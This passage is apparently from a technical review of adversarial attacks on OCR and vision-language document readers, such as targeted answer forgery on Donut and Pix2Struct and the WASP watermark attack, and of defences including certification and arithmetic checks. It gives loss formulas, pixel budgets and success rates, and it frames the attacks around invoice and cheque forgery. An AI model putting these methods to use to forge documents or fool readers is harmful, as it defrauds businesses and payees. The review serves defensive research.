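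In one example line, TrOCR misread "Thetans" as "Rhetau" when the change to the image had a relative size of 0.001. At 0.01, it wrote words that made some sense together but had nothing to do with the line. At 0.1, it wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /". Only at this last size was the change in this example easy to see.

For the targeted attacks, they chose a random position in each line and tried to make the model output its tenth most likely token there, with the rest of the text unchanged. They also tried a method based on backward error analysis. It calculates the smallest total change that would raise the target token's score above the current token's if the scores were linear, applies half of that change, and repeats this five times.

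Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on 25.7% of the lines, FGSM on 8.5% and the backward-error method on 8.4%. In a separate example that Beerens wrote by hand and scanned, the transcription changed from "A robot may not injure a human being" to "A robot may now injure a human being".

These rates are far below the 99% that Xu and colleagues reached on CRNN and TRBA, but they do not show that transformers are safer. Beerens and Higham used the same $c$ for every line and stopped after at most 50 steps, so a better-tuned attack might have succeeded much more often. The reader was fairly easy to disrupt when the attack did not have to produce a particular text.

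Some of the successful attacks may work only until the image is saved, because the changes are very small and Beerens and Higham don't report rounding their images to whole grey levels. The successful Carlini and Wagner attacks typically had a relative size of 0.003, which on white paper averages less than one grey level per pixel in an ordinary image file. Beerens and Higham tested the other two targeted methods mainly below 0.001, because larger changes generally worked no better. At that size, FGSM changes each pixel by about a quarter of a grey level, which rounding would erase.

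### Choosing the answer to a question

An accounts department with a Donut-style reader might put the same question to every invoice. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, consider an attacker who knows this question, has the model's parameters and wants a particular answer $y^*$:

$$\min_\delta\ L\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,q,\,y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

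Here $q$ is the question and $\phi$ the reader's preprocessing. The attacker may alter the whole page or only a small patch.

The ordinary training loss stalled in early experiments, so for Donut they wrote another:

$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_t[k]-z_t[y^*_t]\Big)$$

where $z_t[k]$ is the score of token $k$ at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the wanted answer. A term falls to zero as soon as the wanted token has the highest score, so the attack puts no further effort into that token.

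Pintore and colleagues tested two readers on 1,000 invoice-related documents, each with five questions. Pix2Struct, with 282 million parameters, draws the question as a header above the page, where the attacker cannot alter it. Donut, with 176 million, receives the question as text. They rewrote the preprocessing so that gradients could pass through it, and rounded the pixels after every step. They then saved the images and tested them on unmodified copies of the models, so their results avoid the doubt about rounding in the TrOCR experiments.

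| | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page: largest change, in grey levels | 8 | 32 |
| Whole page: chosen answer returned | nearly 100% | just under 80% |
| Patch: largest change, in grey levels | 96 | 96 |
| Patch: chosen answer returned | almost 100% | under 20% |

The patch was a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side, so it covers 1.6% of an A4 sheet. A forger could therefore change what Pix2Struct answers without touching the number in question, and could disguise the patch as a stamp or logo. On Donut, only the whole-page attack worked often. Its limit of 32 levels is slightly higher than the one Deng and colleagues set for their pale background pattern, which is visible on white paper. The whole-page attack may therefore be more visible than Pintore and colleagues suggest.

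The target answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any string, including an amount of money, but their success rates don't measure this. They also didn't test whether a false total would agree with the other figures on the page.

Controlling several answers at once was harder. Success on Donut fell almost to zero with two questions, but declined more gradually on Pix2Struct. Answers to questions the attack was not optimised for mostly stayed the same. This suits a forger who wants to change only one field, but an attacker who wrongly guesses which question will be asked will probably fail.

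Untargeted attacks on a single question were also highly successful after only one gradient step. Those results are weaker evidence because both readers did poorly on these documents before any attack, and the study counted any answer that differed from the correct one as a success. Without an attack, the answers' average similarity to the correct ones was 51% for Pix2Struct and 41% for Donut. The targeted results do not have this problem, since neither reader would often output "Try later" without an attack.

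### Watermarks that disturb the whole page

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP, an attack that removes the need to know what question the reader will be asked. WASP starts with a page that already has a visible watermark and changes only the pixels in the watermark's strokes. Chen, Sun and Xu's earlier attack, FAWA, also hid its changes in a watermark, but it needed a target text, whereas WASP is designed only to make the reader's internal representation of the page differ from that of the original.

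The usual watermark repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across the page and covers about 8% of it. If $x_w$ is the page with this watermark and $M$ the mask of its strokes, the altered page is

$$x'=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_w+M\odot\delta\big),\qquad|\delta|\le0.5$$

The limit is half the pixel range, far more than the other attacks allow, though the average change is smaller.

Let $z_i$ be the vector that the visual part of the model produces for patch $i$ of the clean page, and $z_i'$ the corresponding vector for the altered page. The basic loss is

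$$\ell_i=\max\big(0,\cos(z_i,z_i')\big),\qquad L_{\text{hinge}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once the cosine for a patch reaches 0, the attack stops working on that patch and continues with the others.

An average can hide a small region that has survived. Suppose 90 background vectors have reached zero, but ten vectors for a line of text still have a cosine of 0.8. The average is only 0.08, although the line may contain the answer. The grouped version of the loss first computes an average $s_r$ for each of $R$ regions and then combines them:

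$$L_{\text{group}}=\frac1\beta\ln\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R e^{\beta s_r}\Big)$$

With the value used, $\beta=10$, the loss in the example is 0.73, and almost all the gradient comes from the surviving line. A further term penalises large or jagged pixel changes.

Han and colleagues attacked two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL (about 7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (about 8 billion). They used all 5,349 validation questions from DocVQA, which asks about document pages, and a sample of 1,592 from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. The table counts questions that the model answered correctly on the clean image but got wrong or failed to answer after the attack. Another language model judged the answers by a fixed set of rules.

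| Image | Qwen, DocVQA | InternVL, DocVQA | Qwen, TextVQA | InternVL, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% | 5.68% | 7.40% |
| Random changes in the strokes | 5.21% | 8.29% | 5.98% | 8.37% |
| WASP, basic loss | 87.60% | 69.69% | – | – |
| WASP, grouped loss | 96.81% | 71.93% | 58.31% | 55.87% |

The random changes fell in the same strokes as WASP's and were about as strong, but they did hardly more harm than the plain watermark, so the damage comes from the optimisation. This comparison is much better evidence than the earlier watermark studies offered. However, all these attacks are untargeted. In one example, the correct answer was 26,761 and Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds", a figure the attacker had not chosen.

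Han and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to judge the readability of 200 pages each, and no volunteer saw more than one version of a page. The volunteers said that all the original text was readable in 99.2% of the clean pages, 98.4% of those with a plain watermark, 97.9% of those altered to fool Qwen, and 97.6% of those altered to fool InternVL. They had unlimited time and could zoom in, but they were not asked to type what they read or to say whether the watermark looked suspicious.

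The watermark can cause failures even when it barely overlaps the text. On 200 pages, the researchers compared watermarks of the same area placed mainly over text or mainly in the background. The background watermarks had only 1.36% of their strokes inside text blocks, yet they made Qwen fail on 99.05% of the questions. InternVL failed on 21.62% with the background watermarks and 64.13% with those over text.

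Han and colleagues hypothesise that the difference arises because Qwen's encoder processes the page as a whole, while InternVL's encodes separate tiles and a thumbnail, which would confine much of the disturbance to the tiles where it occurs. The attack on InternVL also succeeded more often with a larger watermark, rising from 23% of the time when the watermark covered 2% of the page to 78% when it covered 10%.

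Resizing greatly weakens the attack on Qwen. When Han and colleagues limited the page's longer side to 1,280 pixels, success on a smaller set of pages fell from 97.6% to 16.6%, not far above the 9.1% for a plain watermark. Optimising the attack for several sizes raised success at that limit to 32.9%, but reduced it to 86.0% at the original size. Success against InternVL fell less, from 72.0% to 48.9% at the same limit.

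The same watermarks also worked on some models not used in the attack. In the table, Mistral and Vicuna refer to two versions of LLaVA, another open vision-language model.

| Made on | Tested on | Plain watermark | WASP watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 8 billion parameters | InternVL, 2 billion | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA, Mistral version | LLaVA, Vicuna version | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | 6.1% | 17.1% |
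| Qwen | InternVL | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL | Qwen | 5.2% | 11.4% |

The attack transferred well only between models of the same family, and even then it transferred weakly between Qwen models. Across the two families, it added three to six percentage points to the effect of the plain watermark.

### A parser that loses its place

Han and colleagues used MinerU2.5 to find out which stage fails. They optimised watermarks against the visual vectors of its layout stage and ran the complete parser on 1,651 pages. The average edit distance for text, scaled from 0 for a perfect transcript to 1 for an empty one, was 0.064 with a plain watermark and 0.839 with the optimised WASP watermark. Recognition of tables and formulas worsened as much.

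They then ran two tests on 200 of the pages. In one, the parser took the layout from the clean page and read the text from the altered page, and in the other it did the reverse.

| Layout from | Text read from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.072 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.843 |

Most of the damage came from text that never reached MinerU2.5's recognition step. The model found no regions in 37 of the 200 cases, and the average share of real content inside its regions fell from 90% to 41%. It could read the altered text almost as well as clean text when given the right regions, but failed even on a clean page when given the wrong ones.

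The attack targeted only the layout stage of MinerU2.5, which processes a thumbnail, so it doesn't show that the recognition stage is robust. The recognition stage receives crops at a different resolution, and a watermark optimised for those crops might make MinerU2.5 misread them too. A forger would find misread text more useful than an empty page, which a program can easily detect.

### When only the text comes back

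DeepSeek-OCR's parameters are public, but Sun and colleagues tried to attack it using only the text it returns, as an attacker would have to with most online readers.

Their loss uses the same similarity ratio, $\rho$, that decides whether an attack has succeeded. If $y_0$ is the clean reading and $y_t$ the attacker's text, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unt}}(x')=\rho\big(f(x'),y_0\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{tar}}(x')=1-\rho\big(f(x'),y_t\big)$$

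A string has no gradient, so they estimate one. They draw a random pattern $u_i$ with one value for each pixel value, add a little of it to the image, subtract the same amount from another copy, and compare the two readings. With $q$ patterns and a step of size $h$, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q\frac{\mathcal L(x'+hu_i)-\mathcal L(x'-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

The attack used four patterns in each of 20 rounds. Each round took eight queries for the estimate and one to check the result. Including the first query on the clean page, the limit was 181 queries per page. No pixel could change by more than 8 grey levels.

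None of the attacks on the nine English pages met the similarity threshold of 0.05. The targeted runs on Chinese pages did not change the output. On two demonstration pages outside the formal test, the attacks severely damaged the output but did not control it. On one page, DeepSeek-OCR repeated a passage about schoolchildren and then printed parts of its own instructions. On the other, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151, and the phrase the attackers wanted did not appear.

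The method needs the same number of readings for an image of any size, but its gradient estimate becomes less accurate as the image grows. If the loss were smooth, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $\sqrt{q/n}$ for $q$ patterns and an image with $n$ values. A colour page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, so four patterns would give a cosine of roughly 0.001, and all 80 patterns from a complete run would give only 0.005. The real loss is not smooth, because many small changes leave the output text unchanged. When that happens, the two readings for a pattern cancel and the pattern adds nothing to the estimate.

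The step size adds to the problem. Sun and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.03, so the first step moves nearly every pixel by 0.03, almost the full limit of 0.031, in a pattern close to random noise. The planned comparison with ordinary noise is therefore essential for judging the collapse on the demonstration pages.

The loss also makes targeted edits harder. If a page has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit, the clean reading already has a similarity of 0.99975 to the target text. The right edit can improve the loss by only 0.00025, and a stray error elsewhere worsens it by about as much. The attacker could compute the loss on the relevant field alone, but most random patterns would still leave that field unchanged.

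### Access to the model and commercial readers

The four studies differ in much more than access.

| Study | Attack steps or queries per image | Largest pixel change | Successful outcome | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beerens and Higham, best targeted attack | up to 50 steps | no fixed limit | exact target text | 25.7% |
| Pintore and colleagues, whole page | 20 or 100 steps | 8 or 32 levels | exact target answer | nearly 100%, just under 80% |
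| Han and colleagues, DocVQA | 250 steps | about 127 levels, in the watermark | wrong answer or none | 96.8%, 71.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | up to 181 queries | 8 levels | almost nothing in common with the clean reading | 0 of 9 pages |

Each gradient computation gives the attacker a direction for every editable pixel, while a pair of readings gives a single number. This is probably the main reason for the gap in results, despite the similar budgets of 181 queries and 250 steps. WASP's success criterion is also easier to meet, since one wrong answer is enough, whereas Sun and colleagues require nearly the whole transcript to change. A white-box attack on DeepSeek-OCR with the same limit of 8 levels would show how much of the gap comes from access to the model, but Sun and colleagues leave that for future work.

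None of the four studies tested a commercial reader, but WASP's transfer results suggest when a page prepared on an open model might also fool one. A product built on an open model may be vulnerable even if the company has changed the language model, because the attack transferred well between two versions of LLaVA with different language models. If the company trained a different kind of visual encoder, the watermark would probably do little more harm than an ordinary one. The service's own resizing could weaken the attack further, and the attacker would not know its settings.

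The computing time these attacks need does little to protect against a forger with one document. WASP took an average of 17 minutes per DocVQA page for Qwen and eight for InternVL. Changing only the intended text is a greater obstacle. None of these experiments made a whole-page reader change one chosen amount and leave the rest of the transcript intact, even when the attacker had the model's parameters.

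## Defences and how far they have been tested

Shrinking the page stopped most of Han and colleagues' watermarks from fooling Qwen, but it stopped fewer when they had optimised the watermarks for several page sizes. Most tests of defences for text readers measure protection only against attackers who have not planned for the defence.

### Cleaning the image before reading it

Binarisation is the obvious way to remove faint grey specks. The digits in MNIST came from binarised images, so a network trained on them is exposed to few other greys. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) suggests that this limited exposure may account for almost all the success of adversarial digits, and that proper preprocessing neutralises them. Its preprocessing uses Otsu's method, which chooses the binarisation threshold from the brightness values in the image. The explanation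 is too broad, because Balkanski and colleagues later fooled a digit network using only black and white pixels.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *A blessing in disguise*, measured the effect of binarisation on single CAPTCHA characters. They compared 77 online workers with a program as the distortion increased through eight levels. Random noise made the characters harder for people to read but hardly affected the program, while FGSM perturbations did the reverse. After binarisation, the program recognised the characters about equally well at every level of FGSM perturbation.

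As CAPTCHA designers, they wanted the perturbation to survive, so they optimised it through the preprocessing that a solver would use. If $g$ is the cleaning step, an attack of this kind has the form

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,t'\big)$$

Blurring is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so the gradient passes through it easily. A threshold blocks the gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it, for the gradient calculation only, with a smooth curve:

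$$s(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-\tau)/\omega}}$$

Here $v$ is the pixel's brightness, $\tau$ the threshold and $\omega$ the width of the transition. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\omega=0.1$, the slope is about 0.07 at a white pixel and 2 at a grey pixel of brightness 0.6. The gradient is therefore strongest at the grey edges of strokes, where a small change can push a pixel across the threshold. They also averaged the scores of four readers with different convolutional networks, so that the perturbation would not depend on any single one, and they report that the combined method was effective.

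A threshold hides the gradient from the attacker without making the recogniser less sensitive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this problem obfuscated gradients and warn that it gives a false sense of security. An earlier example is defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities it first produced. Chen and Xu note that Carlini and Wagner's attack broke this defence.

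JPEG compression also blocks the gradient, because it rounds. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step, and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the step is 40. On blank paper, a fine pattern has a strength of zero, so a perturbation that raises it to 12 is rounded back to zero. In a block that contains part of a letter, the same pattern might have a strength of 58, which rounds to 40. The perturbation raises it to 70, which rounds to 80, so a change of 12 becomes a change of 40. JPEG can therefore remove a perturbation from blank paper but preserve or even strengthen it at the edges of letters.

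The case for JPEG compression as a defence comes from work on photographs. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed it because JPEG discards detail that people don't notice, and because the defender doesn't need to know anything about the model or the attack. Its tests used small photographs and traffic signs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) compares the effect of compression to selective blurring.

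*Shield* (2018) compresses each block of an image at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. It also trains the classifier on compressed images so that the lost detail does less harm to its accuracy on clean ones. The paper argues that the rounding in compression is hard to optimise against because an attacker can only estimate its gradient. But an estimate may be enough, since the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, check each result with real compression, and average over several random choices of quality, much as EOT averages over camera angles.

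Heavy compression weakened Chen and Xu's attacks on text, but they had not optimised the attacks to withstand compression, so an attacker who did so would probably have more success.

Blurring does more obvious harm to the text. Averaging each pixel over a 3-by-3 square shrinks a checkerboard of light and dark changes to a ninth of its strength, while a broad grey patch survives. It also spreads a stroke one pixel wide into three columns, each with a third of the ink. A median filter deletes such a stroke completely, because ink fills only three of the nine pixels. This probably explains why median filtering did so much damage to Chen and Xu's Chinese sentences, which contain many fine strokes.

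Watermark removal has the same difficulty where the watermark crosses a letter. Inpainting made Chen and Xu's text illegible. Against FAWA, whose watermark pixels never fall below a grey value of 123, it should work better to turn every pixel lighter than 100 white, which would erase the watermark and leave the black letters. That works on a clean image file, but a phone photograph may contain shadows darker than the watermark. An attacker who knew the threshold could also choose a darker watermark, though this would make the text somewhat harder to read.

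### Training on altered text

Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead of the image. If $\theta$ stands for the recogniser's parameters, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training attacks the current recogniser, then adjusts its parameters so that it reads the altered image correctly. The attack has to start again whenever the parameters change, so training with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) for each image takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

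*Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks* tested a simpler version on Nepalese number plates. The researchers cut 1,057 characters from photographs of 160 vehicles' plates and trained a convolutional network that read 99.5% of its validation characters correctly. They attacked it with dark horizontal bars, vertical bars and circles. For each shape, the program tried every position at the smallest size, then at larger sizes, until the network made a mistake. The search takes at most several thousand readings per character, and a driver could imitate the result with tape or paint.

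The network read 24.06% of the attacked images correctly. After the researchers retrained it on equal numbers of clean and masked characters, it read 99.74% of the same images correctly, with eight errors. They conclude that such systems can reach close to 100% resilience.

That score measures performance on masks chosen to fool the old network. The researchers also reran the search on the retrained network, which is the more important test.

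| Mask | Attack success on original network | Attack success on retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar | 75.6% | 56.09% |
| Vertical bar | 75.9% | 21.95% |
| Circle | 76.1% | 63.41% |

An attacker who can search again still succeeds more than half the time with bars in one direction and with circles. This may be because training used masks of random size and position instead of searching for the worst one, which replaced the inner maximum in the formula with a random draw. A network can learn to read through most masks and still fail on a few positions, which an exhaustive search will find.

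Even the improvement is uncertain for circles. The three percentages in the last column equal 23, 9 and 26 out of 41, so the second attack may have used as few as 41 images. With a sample that small, chance alone could produce a drop of 13 percentage points. The 99.74% is also optimistic because the test images came from the same 1,057 characters that supplied the training set. The paper does not report the retrained network's accuracy on clean characters, so any loss of accuracy in ordinary use is unknown.

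To see whether the gain extends to other attacks, the researchers show six images altered by FGSM, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's method, all of which the retrained network read correctly. But these perturbations were also made for the original network, which in four of the six cases had only 50% to 54% confidence in its wrong answer. The perturbations would probably have failed on many other networks too.

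Shi and colleagues' CAPTCHA experiment offers better evidence. They trained their LeNet solver on strings altered to fool other networks, and it improved about half as much as when the training also included strings made with the same network as the test images. The gain therefore partly carried over to images made with a network not used in training, although the perturbation method was the same.

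### Proving that a word cannot change

However many attacks a recogniser survives, a better one might still succeed. Certification tries to rule this out with a proof. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, present what they believe is the first such method for text recognisers. For an image $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, it tries to prove that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

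STR-Cert cannot test every altered image, so it calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose the correct letter scores $2v+1$ and a rival scores $2v$, where $v$ can vary between 0 and 1. The first score ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, the ranges alone don't show that the correct letter wins, but subtracting the formulas shows that it always leads by 1. STR-Cert keeps such formulas for every unit in the network and substitutes them backwards, layer by layer, until they depend only on the pixels.

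Many units are not linear, so the program encloses each one between two straight lines. A common unit computes $\max(v,0)$. If $v$ lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(v+1)/2$, which gives 0.5 at $v=0$, where the true value is 0. These gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and the limits may become too loose to prove anything, so the program may fail to certify a word that is safe.

With a CTC output, some frames can change without affecting the text. If three frames read "a", blank and "b", changing the blank to "a" or "b" still gives "ab". STR-Cert lists every symbol that could score highest in each frame. At most three symbols in a frame can be harmless, so certification fails if any frame has four or more candidates. Otherwise, STR-Cert checks all the remaining combinations.

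Shao and colleagues adversarially trained three small recognisers and then certified them. Two use an LSTM, one with a CTC output and the other with an attention decoder. The third, ViTSTR, is a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel. From each of six collections of word images, they took the first 200 words that each recogniser read correctly. The table gives the share of these words that was certified, averaged over the six collections. The second column gives the budget converted to grey levels, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

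| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Grey levels | CTC | Attention | ViTSTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| 0.003 | 0.8 | 72.7% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 39.5% | 29.3% | 55.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | – | – | 25.8% |

These budgets are tiny. An ordinary image file can't store a change of less than one grey level, so the first two rows cover almost no altered files. The exceptions occur when rescaling or conversion from colour averages several one-level changes into a smaller one. Sun and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels, and Chen and Xu allowed about 51. A black speck or a strip of tape changes some pixels by most of the grey-level range, which is far more than any of these certificates covers.

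Results also vary with the images. At a budget of 0.005, the attention reader's share was 52% on one collection of digital images and 11% on blurred street photographs.

The certified share also depends on word length. It drops sharply for the two LSTM readers beyond nine characters, and the attention reader does especially badly from 11. The program has to unfold an LSTM into one layer per step, so its limits become looser as it moves along the word. ViTSTR needs no such unfolding and shows a smaller drop. "Pay 100" would be short enough to avoid the sharp drop, but many invoice and account numbers would be too long.

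Certification took an average of 49 seconds per word image for the CTC reader, 92 for the attention reader and 14 for ViTSTR. At those rates, a page of 400 words would take about five and a half hours with the CTC reader and an hour and a half with ViTSTR. The three recognisers have only 500,000 to 700,000 parameters each, compared with CRNN's 8.3 million. Shao and colleagues could not feasibly certify recognisers of this type with more than one LSTM layer in the sequence stage, which excludes CRNN and Tesseract's neural engine. They also could not certify even one image against rotation in a reasonable time.

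The method does provide good evidence about adversarial training, because a certificate covers every attack within its budget, including those not yet invented. Stronger training increased the share of certified words but reduced accuracy. For the LSTM readers, training with budgets above 0.05 reduced accuracy markedly and barely improved the certified share. For ViTSTR, the best compromise was a training budget of around 0.025.

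A certificate could also help with an image that an attacker may already have altered. If the recogniser's output is certified for a budget of 0.005, and nobody has changed a pixel by more than that, the recogniser would give the same output for the original image. An attacker can defeat this check by making a larger change, which is currently easy.

### Text that people see and models miss

Some text fools vision-language models without any computed perturbation. A word may appear in mirror writing, as a pattern of dots, or as light and shade in an AI-generated landscape. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such images in a benchmark, AdvSpot, and trained a model to read them.

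AdvSpot has 383 images and 389 questions, each about the text in one region of an image. The images cover 13 types of difficulty. Two people independently marked and transcribed the text, and the researchers kept only the regions on which the two agreed. A model's answer counts as correct if it contains the right text, even with other words around it. Some difficulties, such as motion blur and untidy handwriting, can arise by accident, so not every image is an adversarial example in the usual sense.

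An image of a word made of dots can defeat many models at once, whereas a gradient perturbation exploits the parameters of a particular model and often fails on others. The dotted word is hard to read because its strokes appear only when the viewer combines details across a large area. Shrinking the image often helps a model read the word, because it merges the dots into strokes.

To confirm that the way text is presented causes the errors, Cao and colleagues made 500 pairs of images, one plain and one disguised, with the same text in the same place. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, read 99.4% of the plain versions and 25.8% of the disguised ones. When the text was mirrored, it located the words almost as accurately as before but read only 2% of them.

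Their defence trains Qwen3-VL-8B to read such text without changing the view first. In the first stage, one copy of the model, the student, receives the original image. Another copy, the teacher, receives a version that has been resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed to make the text clearer, along with the correct answer and a description of the disguise. The student writes a response, and at each token of the final answer, training reduces

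$$\sum_k p_T(k)\,\ln\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

where $p_T(k)$ and $p_S(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $k$. The sum is zero when they agree. A similar loss applies to the student's reasoning before the answer, with more weight where the teacher is more confident than the student.

In the second stage, the model writes eight responses to each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The tasks are to locate a given text, to read a marked region, to find and read all the text in an image, and to answer a question about it. For reading a marked region, the score is one minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer string.

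The two stages used 50,000 and 70,000 synthetic examples, drawn from 350,000 software-generated images. Other models removed images that were unreadable or that the base model could already read. Accuracy on AdvSpot rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after the first stage and 57.1% after the second. The best of the other models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 47.6%.

| Type of text | Qwen3-VL-8B | ArmorOCR |
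|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Built from symbols | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Built from dots | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Covered by a pattern | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Each type has only 30 or 35 samples, so each of the two small declines is a difference of one answer. The large gains are mostly on disguises that software can generate in bulk.

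Cao and colleagues also tested 400 images that used the same four kinds of disguise but were made with settings absent from training, such as different image generators and overlay patterns. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3%, so the model had learned more than the exact training patterns. On the relevant part of SmuggleBench, a hidden-text benchmark by other researchers, the score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%, and results for handwritten and partly covered text got worse.

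Cao and colleagues describe ArmorOCR's scores on three general OCR benchmarks as comparable with the base model's. Training on disguised text could easily have harmed ordinary reading, and the training included no additional ordinary OCR data. ArmorOCR takes 0.81 seconds on average to answer, compared with 47 seconds for a model that crops and transforms the image as it works.

The tests of ArmorOCR did not include perturbations computed from its own gradients or a search for new disguises that would defeat the trained model. An attacker can compute gradients through ArmorOCR, as WASP did through Qwen2.5-VL, so there is no reason yet to expect it to resist a gradient-based attack.

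### Checks outside the recogniser

A company can also look for signs that its recogniser has misread an image. The simplest check is to have a second recogniser read the same image. Adversarial images transferred poorly between the five recognisers Xu and colleagues tested, and an image that does fool a second recogniser may not produce the same wrong word. A second recogniser with a different architecture should therefore disagree with the first in most attacks that target only one of them.

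The protection is weaker against visible changes. EasyOCR, an open-source reader, identified only 29.2% of the masked plate characters optimised against the Nepalese network, though it may also struggle with single characters because it is built for words. An attacker who knows both readers can target them together. Balkanski and colleagues did this with the two models that read a cheque's amount in figures and in words, and succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. This result is the closest available to a measured failure rate for this check under an adaptive attack.

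Disagreements also occur on clean pages. If two readers each get 98% of words right and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 4% of words, or 16 words on a page of 400. Comparing only the amount and the account number would produce far fewer false alarms.

Checking the output against a dictionary does not stop an attacker who chooses valid words, as Song and Shmatikov did with antonyms. A language model helps little if the altered sentence is still fluent.

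Checking the arithmetic is a more promising defence for invoices. If the net amount is 100, the tax 20 and the total 120, misreading 100 as 700 means the figures no longer add up. To pass the check, the attacker has to produce 700, 140 and 840. That could be hard, since Pintore and colleagues could rarely control two of Donut's answers at once, although Pix2Struct was more vulnerable. Nobody appears to have measured how many adversarial invoices this check would stop, and it cannot catch a changed date or supplier. The check digits in a bank account number expose most random misreadings, but not the substitution of another genuine account number.

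*A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* lists tamper detection as a separate class of defence. Software that looks for pasted or erased text may find nothing, because the attacker leaves the original letters in place. It could look for the perturbation instead, as Tesseract's noise check does, but a strict limit on noise would also reject poor scans. A watermark also makes the changes look innocent. An attacker with access to the detector can add its score to the loss and optimise against the detector and the recogniser together.

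A person who compares the image with the output should notice a wrong amount, because the original text is still legible. Han and colleagues' readability survey did not ask people to find errors in a transcript, so it doesn't show how many errors a tired clerk would miss. The clerk also has to check the image, because a valid antonym or a plausible amount doesn't look wrong in the text alone.

Manually checking every document would remove most of the benefit of OCR, so companies usually have to choose which ones to review. Low confidence is a poor guide, because attackers can design inputs that are misread with high confidence, as Zha and colleagues did with number plates. Random checks don't have this weakness. Reviewing a random 5% of invoices would catch a single forged one 5% of the time, but if someone submitted 20 forgeries, the chance of reviewing at least one would be 64%. For large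 payments, where one success is enough for the attacker, it makes more sense to review every invoice.
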